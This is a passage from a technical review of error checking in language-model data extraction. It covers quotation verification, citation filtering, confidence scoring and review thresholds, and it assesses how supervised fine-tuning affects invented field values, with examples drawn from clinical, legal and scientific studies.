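For the aspirin note, the draft might say "The note gives no dose", which should make null more probable in the final record. If the schema forbids null, the engine will still force the model to enter a dose. Reddy and colleagues tested mathematics, logic and summaries, so their results do not show whether a draft lowers the fill rate in extraction. A hospital could measure this by running the same notes with and without a draft, using a schema that permits null both times.

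## Checking extracted values against the source

An invented dose of 81 mg is well formed, so neither a schema check nor constrained decoding will stop it. To catch it, software has to compare the value with the note, compare it with a second extraction, or estimate how likely it is to be right. The four errors described earlier, for a note that also mentions 50 mg of metoprolol, show what each comparison can find:

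| Check | Invented dose of 81 mg | Aspirin omitted | Metoprolol's 50 mg entered for aspirin | Age 77 instead of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value in the note | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| Find a quotation in the note | caught if the quotation is invented too | missed | missed | missed if the model quotes "Woman, 71" |
| Judge whether the quotation supports the value | caught | missed | caught | caught |
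| Compare with a second extraction | caught if the two differ | caught if the two differ | caught if the two differ | caught if the two differ |

### Quotations that a program can verify

If the model returns a short quotation with each value, a program can search the source for it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the checking program first converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones and collapses repeated spaces. The quotation must then occur in the source as one unbroken span of at least two words and eight characters. The minimum length prevents chance matches such as "no" in "normal".

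Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 model to extract traits such as light tolerance and toxicity for about 410,000 plant and animal species. A program then checked whether the model's supporting quotations appeared in the source text. Of 10.8 million cells to fill, the model left 37.5% empty, and the program rejected 9.5% because the quotation was not in the text. The rejected values were 15.1% of the 6.8 million that the model returned. Fewer than 10,000 values broke the schema's rules, so a schema check alone would have removed almost none. Some of the rejected values were probably right, since changing a single character of a quotation makes an exact match fail.

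An audit of 100 stored quotations found that all of them supported their values. This was an easy case, because the sources were short descriptions written by another language model and the audit excluded safety-related traits such as toxicity. A later check found only 90.1% of the stored quotations word for word in the source, although the filter should have removed the rest. The filter and the later check must therefore have used different tests or different texts.

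A real quotation can still fail to support the value. For the dose in the running example, the model could return "81 mg" with the quotation "started on aspirin", which is in the note but gives no dose. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses a language model to judge such cases for claims based on clinical guidelines. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence, and if it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim. The judge also distinguishes claims that overstate a point in the quotation from claims that add a point, as "81 mg" does. However, the judge may share the extractor's associations, and it may not follow the instruction to ignore outside knowledge.

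Ordinary code can partly check whether the source supports an extracted value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) checks whether a value appears near an expected label, such as "Total:", so that an amount from the wrong part of an invoice gets a lower score. It also checks that line items add up to the subtotal and that the invoice date precedes the due date. A clinical version could require the drug's name and dose to appear in the same quotation. A wrong value can still satisfy every rule, so these checks don't justify the paper's title.

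### Invented citations in court judgments

Legal citations suit automatic checking because most have a number and a year. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal questions, and the sources that decided them, from 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments. Their program tries up to three ways of finding each citation in the judgment:

1. It searches for the citation's text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
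2. If that fails, it converts the citation, and every citation in the judgment, to standard identifiers and looks for a match.
3. If that fails too, it searches for the citation's number and then for its year within 100 characters of the number.

General principles of law, such as proportionality, have no number. The program keeps a principle only if it appears both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles compiled by two tax-law experts.

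The experts checked the 264 citations that the model had returned for 50 judgments and considered 31 of them (11.7%) hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of the 31, along with 7 valid citations, which left 2 hallucinations among 228 citations (0.9%). Both remaining hallucinations combined a number and year found in the judgment with the wrong court.

Principles of law had the highest hallucination rate, at 20 of 29 (69%), compared with 11 of 235 (4.7%) for other citations. But 12 of those 20 did appear in the judgment and weren't principles of law. Under the definition used here, the model misclassified these 12 rather than inventing them, so 19 of the 264 citations (7.2%) were invented before filtering.

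The filter tests only whether a citation is in the judgment. Each expert still considered about a quarter of the citations that passed to be irrelevant to the question they were attached to. The medical code lookup had the same weakness, since it accepted any real code, even if it was the wrong one.

### Pointing to a place on the page

Reviewers can check a value faster if the software shows where it came from. The *ExtractBench* published in July 2026 by LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software, makes this part of the task. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues define extraction as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns each value with its page and a box around the words as evidence.

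The benchmark has 370 business documents of 67 types. One category covers dense documents, mostly forms, whose characteristic failure is "over-extraction", where the system invents a value for a blank field. An invented value lowers both precision and recall. The category's F1 ranges from 54% to 96% across 14 systems, but it does not measure how often systems fill blank fields, because it also reflects omissions, misreadings and documents for which a system returned nothing.

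A value counts as grounded at word level only if it is correct and its box overlaps the reference box closely enough. The measure is intersection over union, the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers, and it must be at least 0.5. The page-level score requires only the correct value and page. The table gives F1 in percent for five of the systems:

| System | Values, up to 10 pages | Values, 11–50 pages | Values, over 50 pages | Value and page | Value and words |
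|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 46.4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 71.7 | 43.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 0 | 0 |

LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, the authors' own product, ranks first overall on values and on both kinds of grounding, but it located fewer than half of the values at word level. The general-purpose systems scored zero because they returned no locations, which the published prompts did not ask for, so these scores are little evidence of what the models could do. The reference boxes on scanned forms may also favour some systems, because one extraction pipeline proposed the boxes before human annotators accepted or changed them.

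On the longest documents, Gemini had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 26.5%. Its errors were mostly omissions, which checks on returned values can't detect. There were only 20 documents of this length, so these scores are less certain than the others.

### Asking the model again

A second call can ask the model to reconsider its answer. Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, built a method called ChatExtract on this idea. It collects material properties as triples of material, value and unit:

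1. The model decides whether a sentence contains the property at all.
2. The software adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence, which often name the material.
3. If there is a single value, the model gives the value, unit and material in separate answers, each of which may be negative.
4. If there are several values, the model puts them in a table. Follow-up questions then suggest that the table may contain mistakes and ask, entry by entry, whether the text really includes the data.
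5. If any answer is negative, the software discards the data.

The main test used 100 sentences that gave a bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression, and 1,912 sentences with numbers but no bulk modulus. GPT-4 had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 87.7% with the follow-up questions, compared with 42.7% and 98.9% without them. Since the sentences contained 179 correct triples, these percentages imply that the questions cut wrong triples from about 237 to about 16 but also removed about 20 correct ones.

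Nearly all the wrong triples came from sentences that contained no data. In sentences with data, precision was at least 99% even without the follow-up questions. Follow-up questions that expressed doubt therefore helped most where the right answer was empty, as with absent fields. The questions also worked better when asked within one conversation. When Polak and Morgan started a new conversation for every question, GPT-3.5's recall fell by 10.7 points, to 54.7%, while its precision barely changed. *Dynamic In-context Learning with Conversational Models for Data Extraction* (2024) later combined similar questions with selected few-shot examples.

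Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, split the second pass into three steps. The model that did the extraction looks for missing items, finds a quotation for each item, and then removes items that the quotations do not support. In their example, the search for missing items adds liver fibrosis to a list of diagnoses. The quotation shows that the doctor had ruled it out, so the last step removes it.

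The effect of the steps was measured on extracting drug names with GPT-3.5 and diagnosis codes with GPT-4. Each table cell gives precision and recall.

| Steps | Drug names | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|
| Original extraction | 0.929 / 0.928 | 0.544 / 0.448 |
| With search for missing items | 0.881 / 0.946 | 0.553 / 0.501 |
| With removal of unsupported items | 0.949 / 0.916 | 0.557 / 0.451 |
| All steps | 0.942 / 0.928 | 0.558 / 0.498 |

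For drug names, looking for omissions added wrong items and pruning removed some correct ones, so the two steps partly offset each other's errors. The full method raised F1 by an average of 0.056 across all models and tasks. In 93% of cases, GPT-4's quotations overlapped with passages that human annotators had marked.

These results are from 2023, and recent systems use the second pass more selectively. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026), GPT-5.4 searched papers for evidence on candidate materials. Three runs got 143, 144 and 145 of 158 cases right, and combining their findings raised this to 154. Combining runs recovers findings that a single run missed, but it also accumulates the hallucinations from each run. The researchers therefore checked every positive finding by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 review the unresolved cases.

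Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, describe a system that reads Chinese records of satellite vibration tests and fills 76 fields, which determine how strongly engineers may shake the hardware. The system asks again only about fields whose quotations fail the check and that are used in a later calculation. The second request contains only those fields and the part of the records they came from. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus each produce a record, and the program compares the two because a quotation check cannot detect a value that one model left out. The program also checks units, physical plausibility and agreement with the measurement files.

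The checks stopped all 17 errors in fields that the calculation used, including some that the researchers had inserted deliberately. Without the checks, 16 of the 17 would have entered the calculation. All 20 extracted configurations finally gave exactly the reference result. But the test covered a single set of records, and a coding agent helped prepare the reference answers. The measurement files also provide a source of facts independent of the text, and few hospitals have anything similar.

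### Confidence scores

Software can also score each value by how likely it is to be right and send the low scores to a person. There are several common scores:

- Token probability is usually the average log-probability of the value's tokens, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$, where $m$ is the number of tokens in the value.
- Stated confidence is a number, for instance from 0 to 100, that the model gives when asked how sure it is.
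- Sample agreement is the share of repeated runs, at a temperature above zero, that return the same value.

An invented aspirin dose of 81 mg can score well on all of these measures if the model strongly associates that dose with aspirin. The next section describes a test on court rulings in which minimum token probability also failed.

The usual way to compare such scores is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct values score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong values score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct value scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

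In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested the three scores on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.692, token probability 0.705 and agreement among five samples 0.744. Five samples allow only six different agreement scores, from no agreement to full agreement, so right and wrong values often get the same score.

Stated confidence did better, with an AUC of 0.845, in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 5 read the text of shop receipts. Only 49.0% of the returned values were correct. Values that the software could locate in the receipt's text were right about 35 percentage points more often than the others. A newer model's stated confidence may simply be more reliable, but the two studies are only loosely comparable. In Kumar's study, GPT-4o got 88.6% of fields right on receipts from the same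 collection, so the two papers probably selected or scored the fields very differently.

Many commercial services do not provide token probabilities. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) presents CONSTRUCT, a method that scores the trustworthiness of each field without token probabilities or labelled data. It found errors in output from models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with higher precision and recall than existing techniques. Goh and Mueller both work for Cleanlab, the company that developed CONSTRUCT.

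### Two prompts with different weaknesses

Prompt sensitivity can help detect errors, because when two prompts produce different values for the same field, an error is likely. This works best when the prompts tend to fail in different ways, since similar prompts may produce the same mistake.

Kumar's system, ExtractConf, uses this idea. It processes a document in five steps:

1. A prompt called Hunter asks for each field separately. Under completion pressure, the model tends to return a value even if the field is absent.
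2. A prompt called Mapper has the model scan the whole document and list the values it finds for the target fields. It tends to miss inconspicuous values.
3. Character recognition software reads the page and records how certain it is of each word and where the word stands.
4. The system turns all this into 40 numbers for each field. They describe token probabilities, whether the two values agree, how well the value matches the recognised text, how sharp the image is, and how far apart on the page the two prompts found their values.
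5. A classifier, trained on fields already marked right or wrong, combines the numbers into one confidence score.

If Hunter returns a value that Mapper does not list, that value gets a lower score. In the running example, Hunter might return 81 mg for the dose while Mapper lists only the age and the drug.

ExtractConf reached an AUC of 0.928 on the invoices. The comparison with 0.705 for token probability overstates what the second prompt contributes, because ExtractConf had 1,072 labelled fields to learn from and the simple scores had none. Kumar also trained classifiers on parts of the information:

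| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the two prompts | 0.828 |
| Token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Recognised text | 0.896 |
| Everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| Everything | 0.928 |

Training on token probabilities alone accounts for most of the improvement over 0.705. Adding Mapper raised the AUC by 0.017. The test had 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong, so the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.015 for an AUC of 0.928, and the gain is hard to distinguish from chance. Agreement between two different prompts scored higher than agreement among five samples (0.828 versus 0.744), but the two-prompt method also used a trained classifier.

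The difference between 0.896 and 0.880 is too small to support Kumar's conclusion that document quality predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty. The two most influential numbers also measure how closely the recognised text matches the extracted value, so they partly reflect whether the value appears in the source, not just the quality of the scan.

The paper reports that 99.1% of values were correct when the system accepted the 80% of fields with the highest confidence. This cannot be right as stated, because only 73.4% of all test fields were correct. Even if the accepted fields included every correct one, their accuracy would be only 73.4 / 80 = 91.8%. The 99.1% may refer to a smaller group of fields with very high confidence.

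Kumar, who works for the financial software company Perfios, tested only GPT-4o as the extraction model. Without retraining, the classifier had an AUC of 0.858 on 828 fields from receipts, so some of what it learned carries over to other documents. Kumar reports two calls per document, but querying each field separately would take 55 calls for the 55 invoice fields alone, so it is less clear how many calls the method needs.

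### How many values to send to people

Every check needs a rule for what happens to the values it flags. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* frames this as a choice between accepting a field and sending it to review. The aim is to accept as many fields as possible while keeping errors among them below a limit $\alpha$:

$$\text{maximise } \frac{\text{accepted fields}}{\text{all fields}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\text{wrong accepted fields}}{\text{accepted fields}} \le \alpha$$

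A lower limit means fewer wrong values in the database and more work for reviewers. How much more depends on how often the extraction model is wrong. Suppose a check performs like the filter for Italian citations, which flagged 29 of 31 hallucinations and 7 of 233 valid citations. For 10,000 returned values, it would give these results:

| Wrong values before the check | Values flagged | Share of flagged values that are wrong | Wrong values left |
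|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,387 | 81% | 77 |
| 200 | 481 | 39% | 13 |

With the more accurate model, reviewers see fewer flagged values, but most of them are correct. Deleting flagged values without review would save this work but lose 294 correct values in the second case. ChatExtract used deletion, discarding data after a negative answer. This is acceptable for a list of material properties that is still useful with gaps, but less acceptable for a patient's medication.

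If the software deletes a value, it should replace it with a code such as "needs review", because a null would look like an absent field.

The limit $\alpha$ can also differ between fields. A hospital might accept more errors in follow-up dates than in doses, and send every dose without a verified quotation to a pharmacist. It has to review a random sample of accepted values, as well as the flagged ones, to find out whether it is meeting its limits. The sample should include fields where the model returned null, because these have no quotation to check.

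## Does supervised fine-tuning reduce invented values?

Checks catch an invented dose only after the model has generated it, and someone then has to review or delete it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights so that it is less likely to invent a dose. Studies report that SFT reduces hallucination by up to 90%, but they count different errors as hallucinations, and some compare the tuned model with a weak baseline.

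### How an empty field enters the loss

For extraction, a training example consists of a prompt $P$, a document $X$ and the correct record $Y$, written out as $m$ tokens. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

averaged over all examples. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the correct record. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM*, use this loss to train models that extract information from patients' messages. They leave the tokens of the instructions and the message out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce records and not to reproduce prompts.

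The correct record for the aspirin note has null in the dose field. In the earlier example of completion pressure, the model gave null a probability of 0.40 and a quotation mark 0.60, so at temperature zero it wrote "81 mg". With that probability, the correct token, null, adds −ln 0.40 = 0.92 to the sum. If training raises the probability of null to 0.95, null adds only 0.05, and the software picks it because the quotation mark now has a probability of at most 0.05.

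The training set also needs notes that state a dose, or the model could reach a low loss by always writing null. With both kinds of note, the loss is low only if the output depends on the note. If every training note states a dose, every target has the field filled in, so SFT may strengthen the model's tendency to fill it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *UniversalNER*, ran into this problem when they trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights to find any type of entity a user might name. They had ChatGPT list the entities in about 46,000 passages, then turned each type it had found into a question with a JSON list as the answer. Since ChatGPT listed only types that occurred in the passage, every question had an answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore added questions about types that did not occur, with an empty list as the target, a method called negative sampling. They compared three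 versions on seven test sets from outside the training data:

| Questions with an empty answer | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 31.5 |
| Absent types, all equally likely | 47.7 |
| Absent types, in proportion to their frequency | 53.4 |

ChatGPT, the teacher model, scored 47.5, so the smaller model clearly outperformed it only in the last version. Frequency probably matters because the most common 1% of the 13,020 types in the data accounted for 74% of all mentions. If all absent types are equally likely to be chosen, only about 1% of the empty answers concern common types such as person or date, and the model rarely learns that these can be missing too. By the same reasoning, a clinical training set needs notes with nulls in each field, such as dose or follow-up date, because a large total number of nulls is not enough if they all fall in a few fields.

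The ablation reports only F1, so it does not show how many invented entities disappeared. *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2024) uses a different method for the same purpose. It has the model label every word of a sentence, including words that belong to no entity, and also reports better results.

### Targets that the input does not support

Suppose the hospital trains a model on records from its own database. One patient's note gives no aspirin dose, but a nurse had looked it up in the pharmacy system and entered "81 mg" in the record. The model can reduce its loss on this example only by producing the dose from its association with aspirin, so training reinforces the behaviour that the hospital wants to remove.

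How much harm this does depends on how many such targets there are and whether they follow a pattern. Let $r$ be the share of notes without a dose whose target nevertheless contains one, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to null. If nothing in the notes distinguishes the faulty examples, the average loss at this step is

$$-(1-r)\ln p - r\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1 - r$. With $r$ = 0.2, the model learns to give null a probability of 0.8, and at temperature zero it still returns null. But if nurses mostly looked up doses for patients who went home, $r$ might be 0.7 in that group. The model could then learn to invent doses for patients discharged home.

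Training labels from a language model can have the same defect. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 nano extract records from web pages and trained a smaller model to imitate its output. Three of the authors later checked 100 of GPT-5 nano's records against the pages. They changed 272 of the 858 values, removed 44 and added 23. The checked records came from the test set, but the same process produced the training set, so the smaller model probably learned from many wrong values.

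Software can filter out some of these targets before training. Gu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Domain-Specific Information Extraction*, rejected machine-generated labels unless every extracted phrase appeared verbatim in the source text. Like checks on finished records, this filter does not detect a source phrase placed in the wrong field.

The reverse mistake, labelling a dose as null when the note states one, teaches the model to omit values. *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) found that performance drops when training treats every unlabelled phrase as a negative example, because some of those phrases are entities that annotators missed. Its remedy is to train on a small random sample of the unlabelled phrases, which will include fewer of the missed entities.

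*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) examines a related problem in question answering, where training a model on facts that are new to it can induce hallucinations. An extraction model does not need prior knowledge of a fact that is in the document. But when the target is missing from the document, the model has to supply it from memory, as in question answering.

### Compensation awards in Argentine court rulings

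Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, used real documents to test the effect of unsupported targets. From 650 Argentine civil rulings, they selected 278 about nonfatal traffic accidents with injuries. The task was to extract the percentage of physical, psychological or combined disability, the compensation for each, and the compensation for moral damages. Insurers use these figures to estimate what a case will cost.

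A search step selected the passages most likely to contain the answer. GPT-4 Turbo proposed labels, and people corrected them against the full ruling. This produced 1,120 training samples, called Dataset 1. In some of them, the correct amount was in the ruling but not in the passage the model would see. Vargas and colleagues removed these to create Dataset 2, which had 861 samples. They considered keeping the removed samples with an empty label, but decided against it.

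They trained the models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, here 8 bits. The adapters had a rank of 8 and acted on the attention layers. Training ran for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.00005, with 10% of each dataset held out for validation.

Accuracy was 9.4 points higher with Dataset 2 than with Dataset 1, although Dataset 2 was 23% smaller. This fits the argument about unsupported targets, but ordinary accuracy does not reveal whether the avoided errors were inventions. For that, Vargas and colleagues ran the models on discarded passages, which did not contain the requested value. The table gives the gain from tuning in percentage points:

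| Test | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 70B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary passages | +13.9 | +17.7 | +2.7 |
| Correct answers on passages without the value | +47.8 | +7.8 | – |

The exact gains in the second row, 47.78 and 7.78 points, correspond to 43 and 7 passages out of 90, so the test probably used about 90 passages. LLaMA-2 70B gained less because it seldom invented values before tuning. Untuned LLaMA-2 7B was 19.4 points less accurate with passages from the automatic search, which often missed the right one, than with passages known to contain the answer.

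The large improvement from tuning is surprising if the models were trained on Dataset 2, which should contain few or no empty targets. Perhaps every target in it could be found in its passage, so the models learned to copy, and copying fails visibly when the passage doesn't contain the value. The discarded passages also came from the same rulings as the training data, which may have made the test easier.

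The accuracy figures are uncertain, partly because the main test set had only 120 samples from 30 rulings. At that size, an accuracy of 79% has a standard error of almost 4 points, and LLaMA-3 8B's gain of 2.7 points is about three samples. The paper also gives two accuracies for untuned LLaMA-2 70B, 61.7% in the abstract and 58.9% in the conclusion. Tuning raised this to 79.4%, a gain of either 17.7 or 20.5 points depending on the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo reached 86.1% with prompting alone, but it had drafted the training labels, and if it also drafted the test labels, that may have favoured it.

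After tuning, the models' recall was lower than their accuracy. Vargas and colleagues conclude that the models had become more cautious and that a substantial part of the information was lost. A proper test would compare recall before and after tuning on passages that contain the value.

Vargas and colleagues also tried to detect the remaining errors by minimum token probability, flagging a value if its least probable token fell below a threshold. No threshold separated the wrong values from the correct ones, because some correct values contained a very improbable token and the model gave every token in some wrong values a high probability.

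### An 89.9% reduction, and what it counted

*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest reduction. Medical students wrote the notes during a US licensing examination, and each of the ten clinical cases has a list of features that a good note should mention. For each feature, the model has to return the matching words from the note or nothing. On 1,839 notes, fine-tuned Mistral Nemo produced 311 hallucinated features, 89.9% fewer than the 3,081 produced by the same model with four to six solved examples in its prompt. Missing features fell from 6,376 to 708.

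Most of the 3,081 features were probably not invented in the sense used here. Before scoring any model, the software searched the note for each extracted phrase and rejected those it could not find. The remaining hallucinations were phrases that did not match the human annotations. For "no relief with asthma inhaler", for example, a model returned a misplaced value, "tylenol did not help", which is in the note but concerns a different drug. In another note, the model returned "denies dyspnea" and the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same thing. A check of 1,430 features found 68 false positives that were equivalent to a listed feature but nobody had annotated.

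Training had two phases, and the second receives much of the credit in the paper. The first was ordinary SFT. The second, confidence regularisation, had the model extract features from the training notes and added two penalties to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + 0.2\,H + 0.5\,M$$

$H$ grows when the model is confident in a phrase that overlaps little with the annotations, and $M$ grows when it misses an annotated phrase. Only predictions above a confidence threshold were penalized, and the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. $M$ has the larger weight because recall was lower than precision in the first phase.

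Ordinary SFT on only 100 notes had already cut the hallucinated features to 465, a reduction of 84.9%. The final figure of 311 comes from a model that had both the second phase and 700 training notes, so the difference between 465 and 311 does not isolate either. A fairer comparison uses models trained on the same notes. These scores count a feature as found if at least half of its words overlap with the annotation:

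| Training notes | Precision / recall after SFT | Precision / recall after confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.937 / 0.947 | 0.950 / 0.971 |
| 700 | 0.939 / 0.969 | 0.962 / 0.984 |

With 700 notes, the share of returned features that were wrong fell from 6.1% to 3.8%, a useful gain but much smaller than 89.9%. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because the second phase continued from the finished SFT model. A control model trained for the same number of extra epochs with ordinary SFT would settle this.

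With the penalties, the model's confidence matched its performance less closely. Average confidence stayed at 0.84 while performance rose, so the gap between them widened from 0.060 to 0.147 on the standard calibration measure. The model became underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence but would send more correct features to reviewers if a hospital used a fixed confidence threshold.

### Fewer inventions or fewer omissions?

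Fodeh and colleagues report precision and recall for four models before and after tuning, so readers can see which errors SFT removed. They collected 1,137 messages and survey answers, two thirds of them from patients. For each relevant passage, a model must return one of eight codes (such as shared decision-making), one of 26 sub-codes, and the passage itself, copied word for word. A returned passage counts as correct if it shares at least 60% of its words with an annotated one. The baseline is a carefully written prompt with two solved examples.

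| Precision / recall (%) | Sub-codes, prompted | Sub-codes, tuned | Passages, prompted | Passages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.7 / 48.9 | 83.7 / 78.0 | 87.6 / 56.4 | 88.0 / 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 / 31.8 | 79.2 / 76.3 | 74.1 / 62.5 | 87.3 / 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.2 / 24.2 | 75.8 / 73.7 | 62.4 / 51.7 | 85.3 / 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.9 / 11.1 | 77.9 / 66.9 | 72.3 / 43.2 | 84.0 / 85.6 |

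Compared with prompting, tuning the 70-billion-parameter model greatly reduced omitted passages but barely changed precision. Per 100 annotated passages, the number of correct passages returned rose from about 56 to 86, and the number that matched no annotation rose from about 8 to 12. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of unmatched passages fell from about 22 to 13. Unmatched passages could be invented text or real sentences that the annotators had not marked.

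The balance between precision and recall also varied by sub-code. With the largest model, precision for clinical care fell from 83.9% to 74.6% while recall rose from 46.4% to 89.3%. For requests for an opinion, precision rose from 33.3% to 60.0% and recall fell from 54.5% to 27.3%.

Each training message had at least one annotated passage, so the models were never trained on a message whose correct output was completely empty. The scores do not show what the tuned models would return for a message with nothing to extract.

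### Gains in format

Some untuned models score badly because software cannot use their output, even when they have interpreted the text correctly. In Fodeh and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B with a minimal prompt had an F1 of zero for codes and sub-codes, but 50.1 for passages. A better prompt alone raised the scores to 47.1 for codes and 20.8 for sub-codes. Comparing the tuned model with the minimal prompt would have credited SFT with gains that a page of instructions could produce.

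Such gains are likely because most tokens in a JSON record are field names, brackets and quotation marks, which hardly change from one example to the next. A model can therefore reduce its loss considerably by learning the format without learning to extract doses correctly.

*VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from documents, found that format was the main problem for models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Some returned the schema itself instead of a record, and others returned valid JSON with most fields empty. NuExtract 2.0 2B, a model tuned for extraction, never returned the schema and got 90.8% of values exactly right. That is a large practical gain, but tuning could even raise the hallucination rate, because a model that returned no usable values before tuning also returned no invented ones.

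Brach and colleagues measured format and content separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and compared it with the untuned version on 2,714 web pages, using GPT-5 nano's records as the reference. The share of outputs that followed the schema rose from 79.5% to 91.7%, and the number of keys not in the schema fell from 2.64 to 0.33 per record. Brach and colleagues call these extra keys hallucinated fields, but a strict validator would remove them, and the count excludes invented values in requested fields, such as a made-up dose.

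Tuning raised the score for the values themselves from 0.27 to 0.46, where 1 means identical to GPT-5 nano's. Some of this gain must come from learning GPT-5 nano's habits, including its mistakes. Against the 100 records that people had corrected, the tuned model scored 0.45 and GPT-5 nano 0.64. The untuned model has no published score on those records, so they cannot show whether tuning made more values correct. The score measures text similarity, so it understates how many short values are right.

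Choosing the final model by its test score can also inflate results. Training software usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different stages. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a study of extracting merchants' details from financial transactions, reports the best of 12 checkpoints for most of its training runs, chosen by F1 on the test records. The paper acknowledges that this can bias its scores upwards. A prompted model evaluated only once has no such advantage, so a fair comparison requires choosing both the checkpoint and the prompt on separate validation data.

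### Small tuned models and prompted frontier models

Many of the gains above were measured against models that few teams would choose for a new system in late 2026. It would be more useful to compare a small tuned model with a much larger one that has a good prompt.

Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, compared five commercial models with Olava Extract, a model that their employer, the legal software company Onit, had tuned on contracts. A frontier model generated the 89,517 training labels. Other models then judged their quality, and software checked that the quoted clauses were in the contracts. The test used 24 public contracts with 508 values labelled by lawyers. The last two columns are estimates from the published precision and recall:

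| Model | Precision | Recall | Wrong values | Missed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.812 | 0.874 | 103 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.783 | 0.860 | 121 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.777 | 0.862 | 126 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.686 | 0.902 | 210 | 50 |

Olava Extract returned about half as many wrong values as GPT-5.4 but missed about 14 more values. It made slightly fewer errors of both kinds than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that lead is small for a test on 24 contracts, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests.

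Lincoln and colleagues describe the higher precision as fewer hallucinated answers. However, their scorer did not convert dates or amounts to a common format, and some fields had to match the lawyers' wording exactly, so a correct answer in a different form could count as wrong. This favors a model tuned on the required form. The commercial models had the same prompt as Olava Extract, without examples, and a few examples might have narrowed the gap. The paper also gives no score for Olava Extract's base model, so readers cannot tell how much of its performance came from SFT.

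The contracts also offered few chances to invent values, because Lincoln and colleagues drew them from documents in which a first automatic pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields. A company that searches thousands of short agreements for rare clauses will encounter many more absent fields.

Brach and colleagues' results are less favourable to small models. On their 100 corrected records, GPT-5.6 scored 0.60 for values, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 and the tuned model scored 0.45. The confidence intervals for Sonnet and the tuned model overlap considerably. The corrected records started as GPT-5 nano's drafts, which favours GPT-5 nano and perhaps the tuned model, which learned from it. Three of the four authors are cofounders or employees of ScrapeGraphAI, which funded the study, but the results do not favour the tuned model.

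Neither comparison reports how often each model filled absent fields. The tuned contract model's main advantage may be its price. Lincoln and colleagues estimate that it costs 1.8 cents per contract when processing in batches, compared with 15 to 46 cents for the commercial models.

### New fields and new kinds of document

A tuned model has seen particular fields in particular documents, and the benefit may not extend to others. Gu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B, which they tuned on 8,000 extraction examples in computer science and, separately, 8,000 in chemistry, along with general instructions. They then used texts similar to the training data, texts from other parts of the same field, and public test sets with a schema that the model had not been trained on. The table gives F1 for finding entities:

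| | Similar texts | Shifted texts | New schema |
|---|---|---|---|
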